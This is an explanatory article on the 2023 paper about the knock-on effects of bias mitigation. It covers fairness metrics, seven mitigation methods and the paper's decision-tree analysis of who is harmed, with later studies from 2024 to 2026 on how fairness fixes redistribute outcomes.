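# "Explaining Knock-on Effects of Bias Mitigation" (2023), a paper co-authored by Elizabeth Daly

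## How fairness fixes were designed and judged before December 2023

*Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation* (2023) is a short paper by Svetoslav Nizhnichenkov, Rahul Nair and Elizabeth Daly of IBM Research and Brian Mac Namee of University College Dublin. They presented it at Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time, a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2023. It is about bias mitigation, which means changing a model, its training data or its outputs so that two groups of people fare more equally. The authors claim that all seven mitigation methods they tested gave some people an unfavourable outcome "solely on account of mitigation efforts", despite better fairness scores, and that a decision tree can describe who those people are.

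### Four ways to score a hiring model

A company might use a binary classifier to decide which job applicants get an offer. For each applicant, the classifier returns 1, the favourable outcome (an offer), or 0, the unfavourable one. It is trained on a dataset of past applicants, whose recorded outcomes are the ground truth, y. The base model is the classifier trained without regard to fairness, and y′ is its prediction. A sensitive attribute such as sex splits the applicants into a privileged group, which has historically had the advantage, and an unprivileged group.

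Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the ground truth is favourable for 50 of the men and 30 of the women. Call these people qualified, for short. The base model makes offers to 50 men, 40 of them qualified, and to 25 women, 18 of them qualified. Three rates follow for each group:

- The selection rate (SR), P(y′ = 1), is the share of the whole group that gets an offer. It is 0.50 for men and 0.25 for women.
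- The true positive rate (TPR), P(y′ = 1 given y = 1), is the share of qualified applicants who get an offer: 40 of 50 men, or 0.80, and 18 of 30 women, or 0.60.
- The false positive rate (FPR), P(y′ = 1 given y = 0), is the share of unqualified applicants who get one: 10 of 50 men, or 0.20, and 7 of 70 women, or 0.10.

The 2023 paper uses four fairness metrics, all calculated from these rates. The definitions below follow *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's open-source toolkit of the same name. In them, u stands for the unprivileged group and p for the privileged group.

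| Metric | Formula | Ideal value | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | SR(u) / SR(p) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Statistical parity difference | SR(u) − SR(p) | 0 | −0.25 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(u) − TPR(p) | 0 | −0.20 |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [(FPR(u) − FPR(p)) + (TPR(u) − TPR(p))] | 0 | −0.15 |

Disparate impact comes from American employment law. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) adopted a version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule", under which a ratio of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. The hiring model's ratio of 0.5 is well below that threshold. Disparate impact and statistical parity difference both reach their ideal values when the two groups are selected at the same rate, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first "statistical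 parity by another name". When the rates differ, the two measures can give very different impressions. If a model selects 1% of one group and 2% of the other, the ratio of 0.5 looks serious, while the difference of −0.01 looks negligible.

Neither of these two metrics uses the ground truth, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected to parity for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A perfect model that made offers to exactly the 50 qualified men and the 30 qualified women would still score −0.20 on statistical parity. A company could also satisfy parity by hiring qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportion. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups, and a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rate to match. Average odds difference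 is related to equalized odds but looser. It averages the gaps in the two rates, so a gap of +0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other give a score of zero even though neither rate matches.

The weakness of Hardt and colleagues' approach is that it assumes the dataset's labels are correct. If past managers turned away able women, the dataset lists those women as unqualified, and a model that repeats the managers' mistakes will look accurate. Feldman and colleagues argued more generally that a drop in accuracy may be the desired result where the accuracy came from past discrimination.

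### Two routes to the same score

The hiring model can reach perfect statistical parity, with a disparate impact of 1 and a statistical parity difference of 0, in more than one way. The company could make offers to 25 more women, so that 50 men and 50 women get one and nobody loses an offer. It could also withdraw offers from 25 men, leaving 25 men and 25 women with offers. No woman would gain from this, and at least 15 qualified men would lose their offers, since only 10 of the men with offers were unqualified. A company with exactly 75 posts to fill could do neither and would have to move about a dozen offers from men to women.

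Equal opportunity difference uses the ground truth but has the same ambiguity. It falls to zero if the company makes offers to six additional qualified women, which raises their true positive rate to 0.80, or if it rejects ten additional qualified men, which lowers theirs to 0.60.

Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of ground truth, prediction and group membership. If an offer is taken from one qualified man and given to another, all four metrics stay the same. They therefore can't be used to identify whose outcomes a fix has changed, which matters because methods with similar scores can affect different people.

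### Three stages, seven methods

Researchers sort mitigation methods by where they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training process, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), Hort, Chen and colleagues surveyed 341 publications and counted 123 that used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some in more than one category. In practice, developers' choice of method often depends on which parts of the system they can access. For example, a company that buys its model from a vendor and sees only the outputs can only use post-processing.

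Nizhnichenkov and colleagues tested two pre-processing methods, two in-processing methods and three post-processing methods, all in the implementations of the AI Fairness 360 toolkit.

**Pre-processing.** Learning Fair Representations (LFR) replaces each person's features with a new encoding that keeps as much useful information as possible while hiding which group the person belongs to. Disparate Impact Remover (DIR) edits the feature values so that all groups have the same distribution, but keeps each person's rank within their group. Feldman and colleagues, who devised DIR, illustrate it with invented test scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men. After a full repair, both groups average 475. A man near the top of the male range who scored 500 and a woman at the same rank among women who scored 750 both end up with 625.

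**In-processing.** Prejudice Remover (PR) adds a penalty for discrimination to the quantity that training minimises, which makes the model less dependent on the sensitive attribute but also less accurate. Gerry Fair (GF), which Michael Kearns and colleagues introduced in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), addresses models that look fair for women as a whole and for older people as a whole but treat older women badly. It sets up a game in which a learner fits an accurate model, an auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst fairness violation, and the learner adjusts. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites 2019 experiments in which common mitigation methods often met their targets for whole groups but left substantial violations in such subgroups.

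**Post-processing.** Reject Option Classification (ROC) acts on the people the model is least certain about, whose scores fall in a band around the cut-off between yes and no. It gives unprivileged people in this band the favourable outcome and privileged people the unfavourable one. Equalized Odds (EO) flips some of the base model's decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise the groups' true and false positive rates with as few errors as possible. Calibrated Equalized Odds (CEO) also looks for flip probabilities that bring the groups' error rates together, but it starts from calibrated scores, where about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be favourable cases.

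These designs differ in how openly they create losers. Reject Option Classification routinely takes offers away from privileged applicants near the cut-off. Equalized Odds flips some decisions at random, with a probability that depends only on a person's group and original decision, so two men with the same original decision run the same risk whatever else is in their applications. In Learning Fair Representations, nobody chooses who loses. The losses result from training the model on altered data, and finding who lost requires comparing each person's predictions before and after mitigation.

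The usual evaluations did not make that comparison. Bellamy and colleagues ran the nine methods then in their toolkit on three datasets, with 25 random splits of each, and plotted the four metrics above against balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on favourable cases and its accuracy on unfavourable ones. On census income data, with race as the sensitive attribute, Reject Option Classification improved fairness considerably but significantly reduced accuracy, while the two equalized-odds methods hardly changed either. These results help in choosing a method, but the charts show only averages, so a method that helped 50 women would look the same as one that helped 80 and harmed 30 if the resulting rates were equal.

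### Earlier work on where two models differ

Daly and Nair came to this problem from their earlier work on describing, in terms a person can read, how two models built for the same task differ. That work was motivated by routine maintenance, in which companies retrain their models and check that accuracy has held up, but may miss a change that matters to one segment of users. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *What Changed?*, cite a hospital readmission model that staff had learned to rely on for elderly patients. An update raised the model's overall accuracy but introduced new errors for those patients.

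Their method takes two binary classifiers and the data used to train each. It approximates each classifier with a set of Boolean rules, such as "if education and age are above certain thresholds, predict high income". Small changes in the data can produce rules that look quite different but mean much the same, so a technique they call grounding penalises the second rule set for dropping rules found in the first. The method then matches rules across the two sets and outputs the matched and unmatched rules, with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

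In the researchers' worked example, two models of census income had similar accuracies, 0.80 and 0.84, but the similarity of their rule sets was only 0.44. The rules reproduced 94% of the second model's decisions but only 81% of the first's, so part of the apparent difference may come from the approximation rather than the models. The controlled test is more persuasive. The researchers changed the training labels of people who fitted a known rule, retrained the model, and checked whether the comparison picked out that rule. It did so in almost all cases when the change was strong and the grounding penalty small.

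*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023), again with Nair and Daly as co-authors, replaced the paired rule sets with a single joint surrogate tree. The method takes two models, treated as black boxes, and a set of cases, which need no ground-truth labels because the models' own predictions serve as labels. It grows one decision tree that imitates both models, using shared questions for as long as it can and forking where the two models need different ones. From the forks it extracts "diff rules", each describing a region where the models are likely to disagree.

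Across 13 datasets, the joint tree needed about 21 rules on average, against 337 for two separately built trees. It was about as precise as the separate trees but found fewer of the real disagreements, with recall lower by about 23% on average. Its performance varied widely. For one pair of models on the census data, which disagreed on 20% of cases, Haldar and colleagues found 88% of the disagreements, and 96% of the cases they flagged were real. For a pair that disagreed on 11% of cases in a waveform dataset, they found 2% of the disagreements, and only a tenth of the flagged cases were real. A fairness fix may well change only a small set of decisions, and such sets can be very hard to describe with a shallow tree.

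The case study in the same paper applies a fairness intervention to a model that predicts who will respond to an advertisement, using synthetic data based on a real advertising campaign. A search for biased subgroups identified non-homeowners, for whom the model predicted far more responses than actually occurred. With non-homeowners as the privileged group, disparate impact was 0.48. After Haldar and colleagues applied Reject Option Classification, disparate impact rose to 1.1 and balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.572 to 0.568, so the fix had worked by the usual standards.

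The joint surrogate tree showed cohorts of non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34 for whom the mitigated model predicted a response and the base model had not. These people belonged to the group that was already over-predicted, so the mitigation changed their predictions in the wrong direction. The paper does not explain this result, which is unexpected from a method meant to take favourable predictions away from the privileged group. The model was also not a good one, since a coin toss would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy. The disparate impact of 1.1 did not reveal the change in these cohorts.

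## How the 2023 paper identifies the people affected

Nizhnichenkov and colleagues used a single ordinary decision tree, which they call the meta-classifier, to describe who is affected by a fairness fix. It is simpler than the joint surrogate tree. They built it in two stages, or pipelines. The first produces the mitigated predictions, y″. The second labels each person by how they fared and trains the tree to predict that label from the person's features.

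### The three datasets

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht Fairness Recruitment | 4,000 | Whether the applicant got a job offer | Gender, age, nationality |
| Adult Census Income | 32,561 | Whether the person earns over $50,000 a year | Age, race, sex and others |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Whether the customer subscribed to a term deposit | Age |

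Each row of the synthetic Utrecht data describes an invented applicant, with details such as degree, grade, programming experience and sport, along with the company applied to. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, a thesis on automated machine learning tools for hiring, describes the recorded outcome as the actual decision of one of four companies. About 32% of applicants were accepted, with higher rates for men, rugby players and applicants to company A. The ground truth in this dataset is therefore what the companies decided, which may differ from what the applicants deserved.

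The Adult data come from the 1994 US census. According to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, the 32,561 records are the training portion of a 48,842-record file in which about 24% of people earn over $50,000. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues removed duplicates and replaced missing values with "unknown". The third dataset comes from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaigns, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012).

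An unfavourable prediction means something different in each of the three datasets. In the Utrecht recruitment data, it means rejection. In the Adult data, someone who earns $60,000 loses nothing when a model puts them below $50,000, unless a lender or employer acts on the prediction. A bank customer whom the model expects to decline a deposit may simply not get a phone call. The word "harm" fits the recruitment data best, which is the smallest dataset and the only synthetic one.

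### From the data to the mitigated predictions

The researchers trained the base model, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), on 67% of each dataset and used it to predict outcomes for the other 33%. The first pipeline uses only this 33%, with its ground truth y and base predictions y′. In the Utrecht data, this is about 1,320 people.

The pipeline first calculates a fairness metric for a known privileged group. It then runs a Multi-Dimensional Subset Scan, which searches for the cohort whose predictions differ most from its recorded outcomes. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, adapted this search from anomaly detection because a model's predictions may be wrong for cohorts that nobody thought to check. A cohort can be any combination of feature values, such as women under 30 with a bachelor's or master's degree.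 Four features with five values each allow almost a million combinations.

The scan gives each cohort S a score. The base model supplies a probability pᵢ for each person i, which corresponds to odds of pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The score measures how much better the predictions would fit the recorded outcomes if everyone's odds in the cohort were multiplied by the same factor, q:

score(S) = max over q of [ log(q) × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q × pᵢ) ]

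Both sums run over the people in S. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a 0.2 probability of the favourable outcome, and 40 of them get it. Their predicted odds are 0.25 and their observed odds are about 0.67, so the best q is about 2.7 and the score is about 10.5. Ten people with the same mismatch would score about 1, so the scan favours large cohorts as well as large errors.

Scoring every cohort would take too long, so the algorithm holds all features but one fixed, finds the highest-scoring set of values for that feature, and moves on to the next until the score stops rising. Some mismatch will turn up by chance in any dataset, so Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes from the model's own probabilities to learn how high a score chance can produce. They tested the scan on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants with no prior offences, the predicted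 reoffending rate was 38% and the observed rate was 29%. They found no significant mismatch by race.

The scan compares a cohort's predictions with the same cohort's recorded outcomes, so it doesn't measure fairness between groups. If women in a company's records got offers at half the rate of men, a model that reproduces the gap exactly will pass the scan and still have a disparate impact of 0.5.

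After the scan, a mitigation method produces y″. The three post-processing methods do this by changing y′, while the other four involve training a new classifier. The new classifier's predictions may differ from the random forest's for some people for reasons unrelated to fairness.

### Gaps in the description

Nizhnichenkov and colleagues pass the scan's result to the mitigation method along with the data, but they don't explain how the method uses it. The scan most likely helps to choose the privileged group, although this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 pipeline, in which that group is already known before the scan begins. In *Interactive Human-Centric Bias Mitigation*, Vejsbjerg, Daly and colleagues (2024) describe a demonstration system from an overlapping IBM team in which the scan helps to choose the privileged group whenever the user hasn't named one. Haldar and colleagues had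 also searched for biased subgroups before treating non-homeowners as privileged.

The researchers also don't state which groups they compared. The Adult results could concern sex, race or age, and the bank results depend on an age cut-off that they don't give. These choices help determine who loses out. Under Reject Option Classification, for example, a different definition of privilege would put different people at risk of losing out.

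The researchers also don't report the settings they used for the seven methods, although they cite an earlier comparison in which changing Prejudice Remover's settings made it improve fairness more but somewhat reduced accuracy. Readers therefore can't tell whether a poor result is due to the method or its settings.

A smaller uncertainty is that the researchers don't explain how their cross-validation fits with the 67/33 split. They report each result as a mean and standard deviation from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and uses each in turn as the test set. If the five parts come from the 33%, each Utrecht test set has only 264 people, and a cohort that makes up a tenth of them has about 26. Results from so few people would vary a good deal from one part to the next.

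### Labels and rules

The second pipeline compares each person's mitigated prediction, y″, with the ground truth, y. It labels the person 0 if the two match, +1 if only the mitigated prediction is favourable, and −1 if only the ground truth is favourable. The researchers call the −1 case negative disagreement.

The decision tree then learns to predict these labels from people's features. It sorts people into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path from the first question to a final group can be read as a rule. An invented example is "speaks no foreign language, has a grade below 60 and applied to company B: −1". Categories such as gender become columns of zeros and ones, so a condition like "gender_female <= 0.50" means the applicant is not female. Because the rules use only features, a company could apply them to new applicants before knowing their outcomes.

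### Why the choice of reference matters

Nothing in the label depends on y′, the base model's prediction. The two pipelines pass y′ along, but the labelling step ignores it. As a result, the three cohorts are familiar quantities under new names:

- The share of people labelled 0 is the accuracy of the mitigated predictions.
- The share labelled +1 is the mitigated model's false positives, divided by everyone in the test set.
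- The share labelled −1 is its false negatives, again divided by everyone. In the notation used earlier for the hiring model, this equals P(y = 1) × (1 − TPR), with the true positive rate calculated from y″.

The published figures confirm this reading. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues report accuracy and the "agree" share separately, and the two match to within 0.1 percentage points for all 21 combinations of method and dataset.

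Ten applicants, A to J, are enough to show the consequences. The first four have a favourable ground truth.

| Applicant | y | y′ | y″ | Paper's label | Effect of mitigation on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Lost an offer |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | None |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lost an offer |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Gained an offer |
| G, H, I, J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

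By the paper's labels, mitigation harmed C and D. But the base model had already rejected D, so mitigation can't have caused that rejection. E lost an offer through mitigation but gets the label 0, the same as someone whose treatment never changed. Counting by label and counting by lost offers both give two applicants harmed out of ten, but only C is included in both counts.

The labels can also miss gains. If the base model had rejected B and the mitigated model had accepted B, the label would still be 0, even though a fairness fix is meant to help people like B.

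Even before any mitigation, the same labelling marks people as "harmed", since comparing y′ with y gives D a −1 and E a +1. Any classifier that wrongly rejects at least one person will have a negatively affected cohort by this definition, so the existence of such a cohort isn't evidence that mitigation harmed anyone. Comparing the two models' false negatives would be more informative. In the example they rise from one in ten to two in ten, so at least one qualified applicant must have lost an offer because of mitigation. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues don't report false negatives for the base model.

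The choice of reference probably also makes it harder for the tree to identify the people labelled −1, because the tree has to distinguish favourable cases among those the mitigated model rejected, using much the same features that model had. Changed decisions should often be easier to describe, because they depend on the outputs of two models that rely mostly on the features. Equalized Odds is an exception because it flips some decisions at random.

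### The case for using the ground truth

The researchers' choice can still be reasonably defended. The base model is assumed to be biased, so its decisions are a questionable standard for what people should receive. E had an offer that the record didn't support, and a company might see withdrawing it as a correction. D has a record that supports an offer but still doesn't get one after the fix. A list of changed decisions would omit D, whereas the paper labels D, like C, as someone denied an outcome their record supports. An auditor can also apply these labels without access to the original model, which may no longer be in use.

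Like Hardt and colleagues' metrics, though, the labels are only as reliable as the recorded decisions. If past managers favoured men, a man who got an offer because of that bias will count as harmed when the mitigated model rejects him. If the model also rejects an able woman the managers turned away, that will count as agreement with the record. Men have a higher acceptance rate in the Utrecht data, which makes this a practical concern, though the gap doesn't by itself prove that the decisions were unfair.

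Even with perfect records, comparing y with y″ can't show what mitigation caused, because C and D look identical without y′. In their later demonstration, Vejsbjerg and colleagues group people by whether mitigation leaves their label unchanged, changes it to the positive class or changes it to the negative class. This comes closer to measuring mitigation's effect, but they don't say whether the starting label is a base model's prediction or the outcome in the uploaded data.

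For the three post-processing methods, comparing y′ with y″ would be enough to identify the people affected, since the method itself makes every change. For the other four, some decisions might have changed in any retraining. To separate those changes from the effect of mitigation, the researchers would have needed to train a second model of the same kind with the fairness component switched off and see which decisions still changed.

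## Later evidence on who loses from bias mitigation, 2024 to 2026

In February 2023, Krco and colleagues released the first version of *When Mitigating Bias is Unfair*, which the December 2023 paper cites. They compared the decision each person received before and after mitigation, a comparison the December paper leaves out. They asked how many people a fairness fix affects, whether different fixes affect the same people, and who those people are. A later revision, which cites work from 2024, turns the study into an auditing framework called FRAME.

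### Counting changed decisions

Both versions start from the set of changed decisions, Δ, which contains everyone whose mitigated prediction differs from the base model's:

Δ = { i : y″ᵢ ≠ y′ᵢ }

Among the ten applicants in the earlier example, Δ contains C, E and F. FRAME, which appears only in the revised version, poses five questions:

1. **Impact size:** what share of all the people assessed is in Δ?
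2. **Change direction:** how many of them gained a favourable decision, and how many lost one?
3. **Decision rates:** what share of each group does the mitigated model now accept?
4. **Affected subpopulations:** which features distinguish the people in Δ?
5. **Neglected subpopulations:** is the mitigated model still unfair within smaller groups, such as an age band?

An auditor needs only a set of test cases and the two models' predictions for them to answer all five questions. One option Krco and colleagues suggest for the fourth is a decision tree that predicts who is in Δ, which would be the 2023 meta-classifier with a different label.

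All results below come from the revised version. The researchers trained a neural network as the base model on each of five datasets, including Adult and Bank Marketing, and where possible chose settings that gave the mitigation methods similar accuracy and fairness. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the base model selected women at 36% of the rate for men. The methods that aimed at parity raised this ratio above 90%.

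Mitigation changed 8.6% to 18.9% of the decisions on Adult, depending on the method. Post-processing methods generally changed the fewest, as expected, because they don't retrain the model.

Retraining the same method also changes who it affects. Learning Fair Representations changed 11.7% of decisions in an average run, but only 2.4% of decisions changed in every run. Different methods with similar scores overlapped even less, sharing under 9% of the people they affected across the datasets. Krco and colleagues also found that the features distinguishing one method's affected people from another's changed between retrainings. A decision tree that describes who loses under a method may therefore apply only to a single training run.

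Krco and colleagues consider this arbitrariness unfair in itself. But the original decisions may have been nearly as arbitrary. In an exploratory test, the researchers found that most methods tended to change the decisions the base model was least confident about. Someone just above the cut-off had a weak claim to the original decision too, although reversing it would still hurt them if an employer had already made the offer.

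On Adult, every parity method except Exponentiated Gradient Reduction worked mainly by moving men to the unfavourable prediction. Exponentiated Gradient Reduction is an in-processing method that trains the model under a fairness constraint. More than 37% of its changes went against parity, meaning that a woman lost a favourable prediction or a man gained one. For Learning Fair Representations, the figure was over 15%.

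However, the methods weren't as closely matched as the researchers suggest. Exponentiated Gradient Reduction was 77.0% accurate on Adult, against 83.2% for the best parity method. On the COMPAS reoffending data, it changed up to 31% of decisions, but many of those changes were new mistakes, since its accuracy was about 12 percentage points below the base model's.

Good overall scores also hid large gaps in selection rates among young people. Among people under 26, the youngest fifth of the Adult data, nearly every parity method left one group's selection rate at less than half the other's.

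### Gains and losses by group

Δ shows which individuals a fix affects. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied which groups gain and lose, and covered far more cases. They applied eight mitigation methods to four types of model on five datasets. They tested each model type on eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, such as Adult with sex, for 32 tasks, and on three combinations with two sensitive attributes for another 12. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random splits and counted only statistically significant changes.

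For the 32 single-attribute tasks, eight methods make 256 method-task pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each rate changed significantly.

| Rate | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 52.0% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate | 50.8% | 7.4% | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| False positive rate | 45.7% | 6.6% | 60.9% | 2.7% |

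The average changes were small. Equalized Odds, the only one of the eight methods that the 2023 paper also tested, lowered the privileged groups' average selection rate from 0.489 to 0.465 and raised the unprivileged groups' average rate from 0.348 to 0.392.

Chen and colleagues call this pattern "zero-sum", which is a little too strong. In a zero-sum game, one side's gains equal the other's losses, but MirrorFair, the method they regard as the state of the art, raised the overall selection rate by 0.023 on average. The percentages in the table also count losses and gains separately, so they establish only that both occurred together in between 41 and 133 of the 256 pairs. A correlation across all the pairs is better evidence of a trade-off. The more a method improved fairness, the more the privileged group's rates tended to fall and the unprivileged group's to rise.

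Two sensitive attributes produce four groups, and the outcome was less predictable for the middle two. The selection rate fell for the most privileged group in 48.8% of cases and rose for the least privileged group in 67.9%. For the second most privileged group, it rose in 23 cases and fell in 25.

### When a loss is a wrong

The people who lost out in these figures were not necessarily wronged. Some favourable outcomes result from bias, and a man who owes his offer to managers' favouritism has a weak complaint if mitigation withdraws it. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that mitigation removes both deserved and undeserved favourable outcomes, judging by the records. The privileged group's false positive rate fell in 45.7% of pairs, so fewer of its members got favourable predictions that their records didn't support. Its true positive rate fell in 50.8% of pairs, so people whose records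 did support a favourable prediction also lost out.

When the number of places is fixed, as at the company with exactly 75 posts, hiring more women means hiring fewer men, so the fact that someone lost can't be an objection by itself. A rejected man could still object to how the company chose whom to reject. He would have a stronger case if he lost the job because of a random flip than if he had been the weakest candidate on the list.

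Levelling down, the hardest kind of loss to defend, closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone, as when the company withdraws offers from 25 men and hires no more women. Earlier studies of image and language models had found that mitigation often levelled down. Chen and colleagues found that unprivileged groups mostly gained in tabular data, so levelling down was not the usual pattern there.

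In Krco and colleagues' tests on the Adult dataset, Reject Option Classification achieved parity by lowering the acceptance rate for men until it matched the rate for women, at about 9%. Learning Fair Representations reached a similar fairness score with both groups at about 17%. If these predictions decided who got a loan, the first method would approve about 90 of every 1,000 applicants and the second about 170. A lender with money for exactly 130 loans would approve too few with the first and too many with the second.

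When the number of places isn't fixed, a company can avoid taking any from the privileged group. Chen and colleagues tried this by applying MirrorFair only to unprivileged groups and keeping the base model's predictions for everyone else. The privileged group's selection rate was significantly higher than under ordinary MirrorFair in 19 of 32 tasks, while the unprivileged group's was unchanged in 31. Accuracy was much the same. The overall selection rate rose by 0.033 instead of 0.023, a difference of about one favourable outcome per 100 people.

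This version still scored as less fair on the usual metrics, with a worse statistical parity difference in 16 tasks, because the privileged group had kept its advantage. Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness of the metrics, and they have a good case when the number of loans or job interviews isn't fixed. But their claim that no group loses doesn't extend to individuals, because a group's selection rate can rise while some of its members lose favourable predictions.

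### A loss for the unprivileged group

The unprivileged group can also lose as a whole. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether bias mitigation makes it easier to work out whose data trained a model. They also measured accuracy before and after mitigation for four subgroups, defined by privilege and recorded outcome. They report that overall accuracy stayed within 1–3%, while accuracy for individual subgroups shifted by up to 33%.

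In the Bank Marketing data, for example, customers under 25 were the unprivileged group. Before mitigation, a decision tree correctly identified 50% of the young customers who had subscribed to a deposit. After reweighing, a pre-processing method that gives some training cases more weight than others, it identified 34%. Adding synthetic training cases reduced the figure to 33%. For older subscribers, the share identified hardly changed, at 46% before and 45% or 44% after. The 2023 paper has no such before-and-after comparison of false negatives, and in this case the additional errors fell on the group that mitigation was supposed to help.

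The other subgroups suggest why. Among customers who hadn't subscribed, the base model wrongly predicted a subscription for 15% of the young and 4% of the older ones. It made favourable predictions more often for young customers whatever their recorded outcome, so calling them "unprivileged" was misleading, and moving towards parity meant making fewer favourable predictions for them. Krco and colleagues divided the same data differently, treating people aged 33 to 60 as privileged, so the missing age cut-off in the 2023 paper is a serious omission.

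A result on COMPAS is more troubling because the predictions concern reoffending. With Calibrated Equalized Odds, which the 2023 paper also tested, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for 65% of non-white defendants who did not reoffend, up from 40% without it. For white defendants who did not reoffend, the error rate barely changed, from 56% to 57%.

### From decisions to language models

Nizhnichenkov extended the 2023 work to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, in his master's thesis at University College Dublin, *Quantifying Fairness and Performance Trade-offs in Bias-Mitigated Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026). The first of its four studies develops the meta-classifier pipeline for tabular data, and the second adapts it to models that process text. He reports subgroup harms in the text models similar to those in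 the first study. If he kept the 2023 labels, these harms need the same before-and-after check.

The third study used a question-answering benchmark that covers several social groups. Mitigation improved fairness on the dimensions it targeted, but reduced fairness on others and made the models perform worse.

The fourth study looks inside the models, as does a paper by all four of the 2023 authors. Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*, examined embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words in context. They measured how similar the embedding of a gender term was to that of an occupation, using cosine similarity, which is higher when two lists point in more nearly the same direction. Repeating this over many texts gave one distribution of scores for male terms and another for female terms.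 They then calculated the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two:

D = max over s of | F_female(s) − F_male(s) |

Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. D ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

The researchers compared two pairs of models. The first was BERT, an older language model, and a version of it whose developers had reduced gender bias with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples with the gender terms swapped. The researchers trained both further to predict which candidates a recruiter would shortlist. The second pair was Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 models with 7 billion parameters.

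Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so in "The man is a firefighter", the word "man" can influence the embedding of "firefighter" but not the reverse. The researchers therefore built and released WinoDec, a dataset of 4,000 pairs of sentences such as "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." It combines 100 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, with 40 gender terms.

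| Model and comparison | D before mitigation | D after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, "HR" | 0.260 | 0.129 |
| BERT, "plumber" | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2, male jobs, both terms in second sentence | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| Llama 2, female jobs, both terms in second sentence | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2, male jobs, gender term in first sentence | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| Llama 2, female jobs, gender term in first sentence | 0.049 | 0.084 |

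The gap narrowed in five of these six comparisons. In the last, it grew from a difference too small to be statistically significant to one that was significant, though still small. The researchers concluded that disparities were "consistently reduced", but this comparison is an exception.

A gap in embeddings is also hard to interpret. Before mitigation, "female" was closer to "plumber" than "male" was, the opposite of the stereotype, so a large D doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the expected bias. As with selection rates, a gap can close because of changes to either group. For "HR", the distance between the original and mitigated scores was 0.455 for "male" and 0.156 for "female".

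The Llama 2 comparison can't isolate the effect of reducing gender bias. Meta trained the chat version to hold conversations and follow safety guidelines, and any of that training could have moved the embeddings. The researchers also didn't test whether the changes in embeddings led to fairer decisions, which they leave to future work. Even for BERT, which they had trained on shortlisting, the results don't show whether any candidate gained or lost a place on the shortlist.

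### Damage to untargeted dimensions

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, provide separate evidence for the spillovers in Nizhnichenkov's third study. They applied four techniques to ten language models, targeting bias about race, religion, gender and profession one at a time. One technique adds instructions to the prompt, two remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal activity, and the fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights. After each of the 160 interventions, they tested the model on all four dimensions, for a total of 640 evaluations.

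Their benchmark, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one irrelevant. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, with 50 as the ideal. A combined score, ICAT, rewards both coherence and balance:

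ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

ICAT scores improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases for the targeted dimension and worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases for untargeted dimensions. Targeting race, for example, lowered the average score for profession by 3.20 points.

ICAT can fall even when stereotyping decreases, because it also measures coherence. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If mitigation brings the SS to the ideal 50 but reduces the LMS to 70, the ICAT falls to 70. Chand and colleagues also examined the stereotype score separately and found many interventions that reduced stereotyping on the target but increased it elsewhere. Others reduced it on the target and elsewhere, so their data don't fully support their conclusion that every intervention involves a trade-off.

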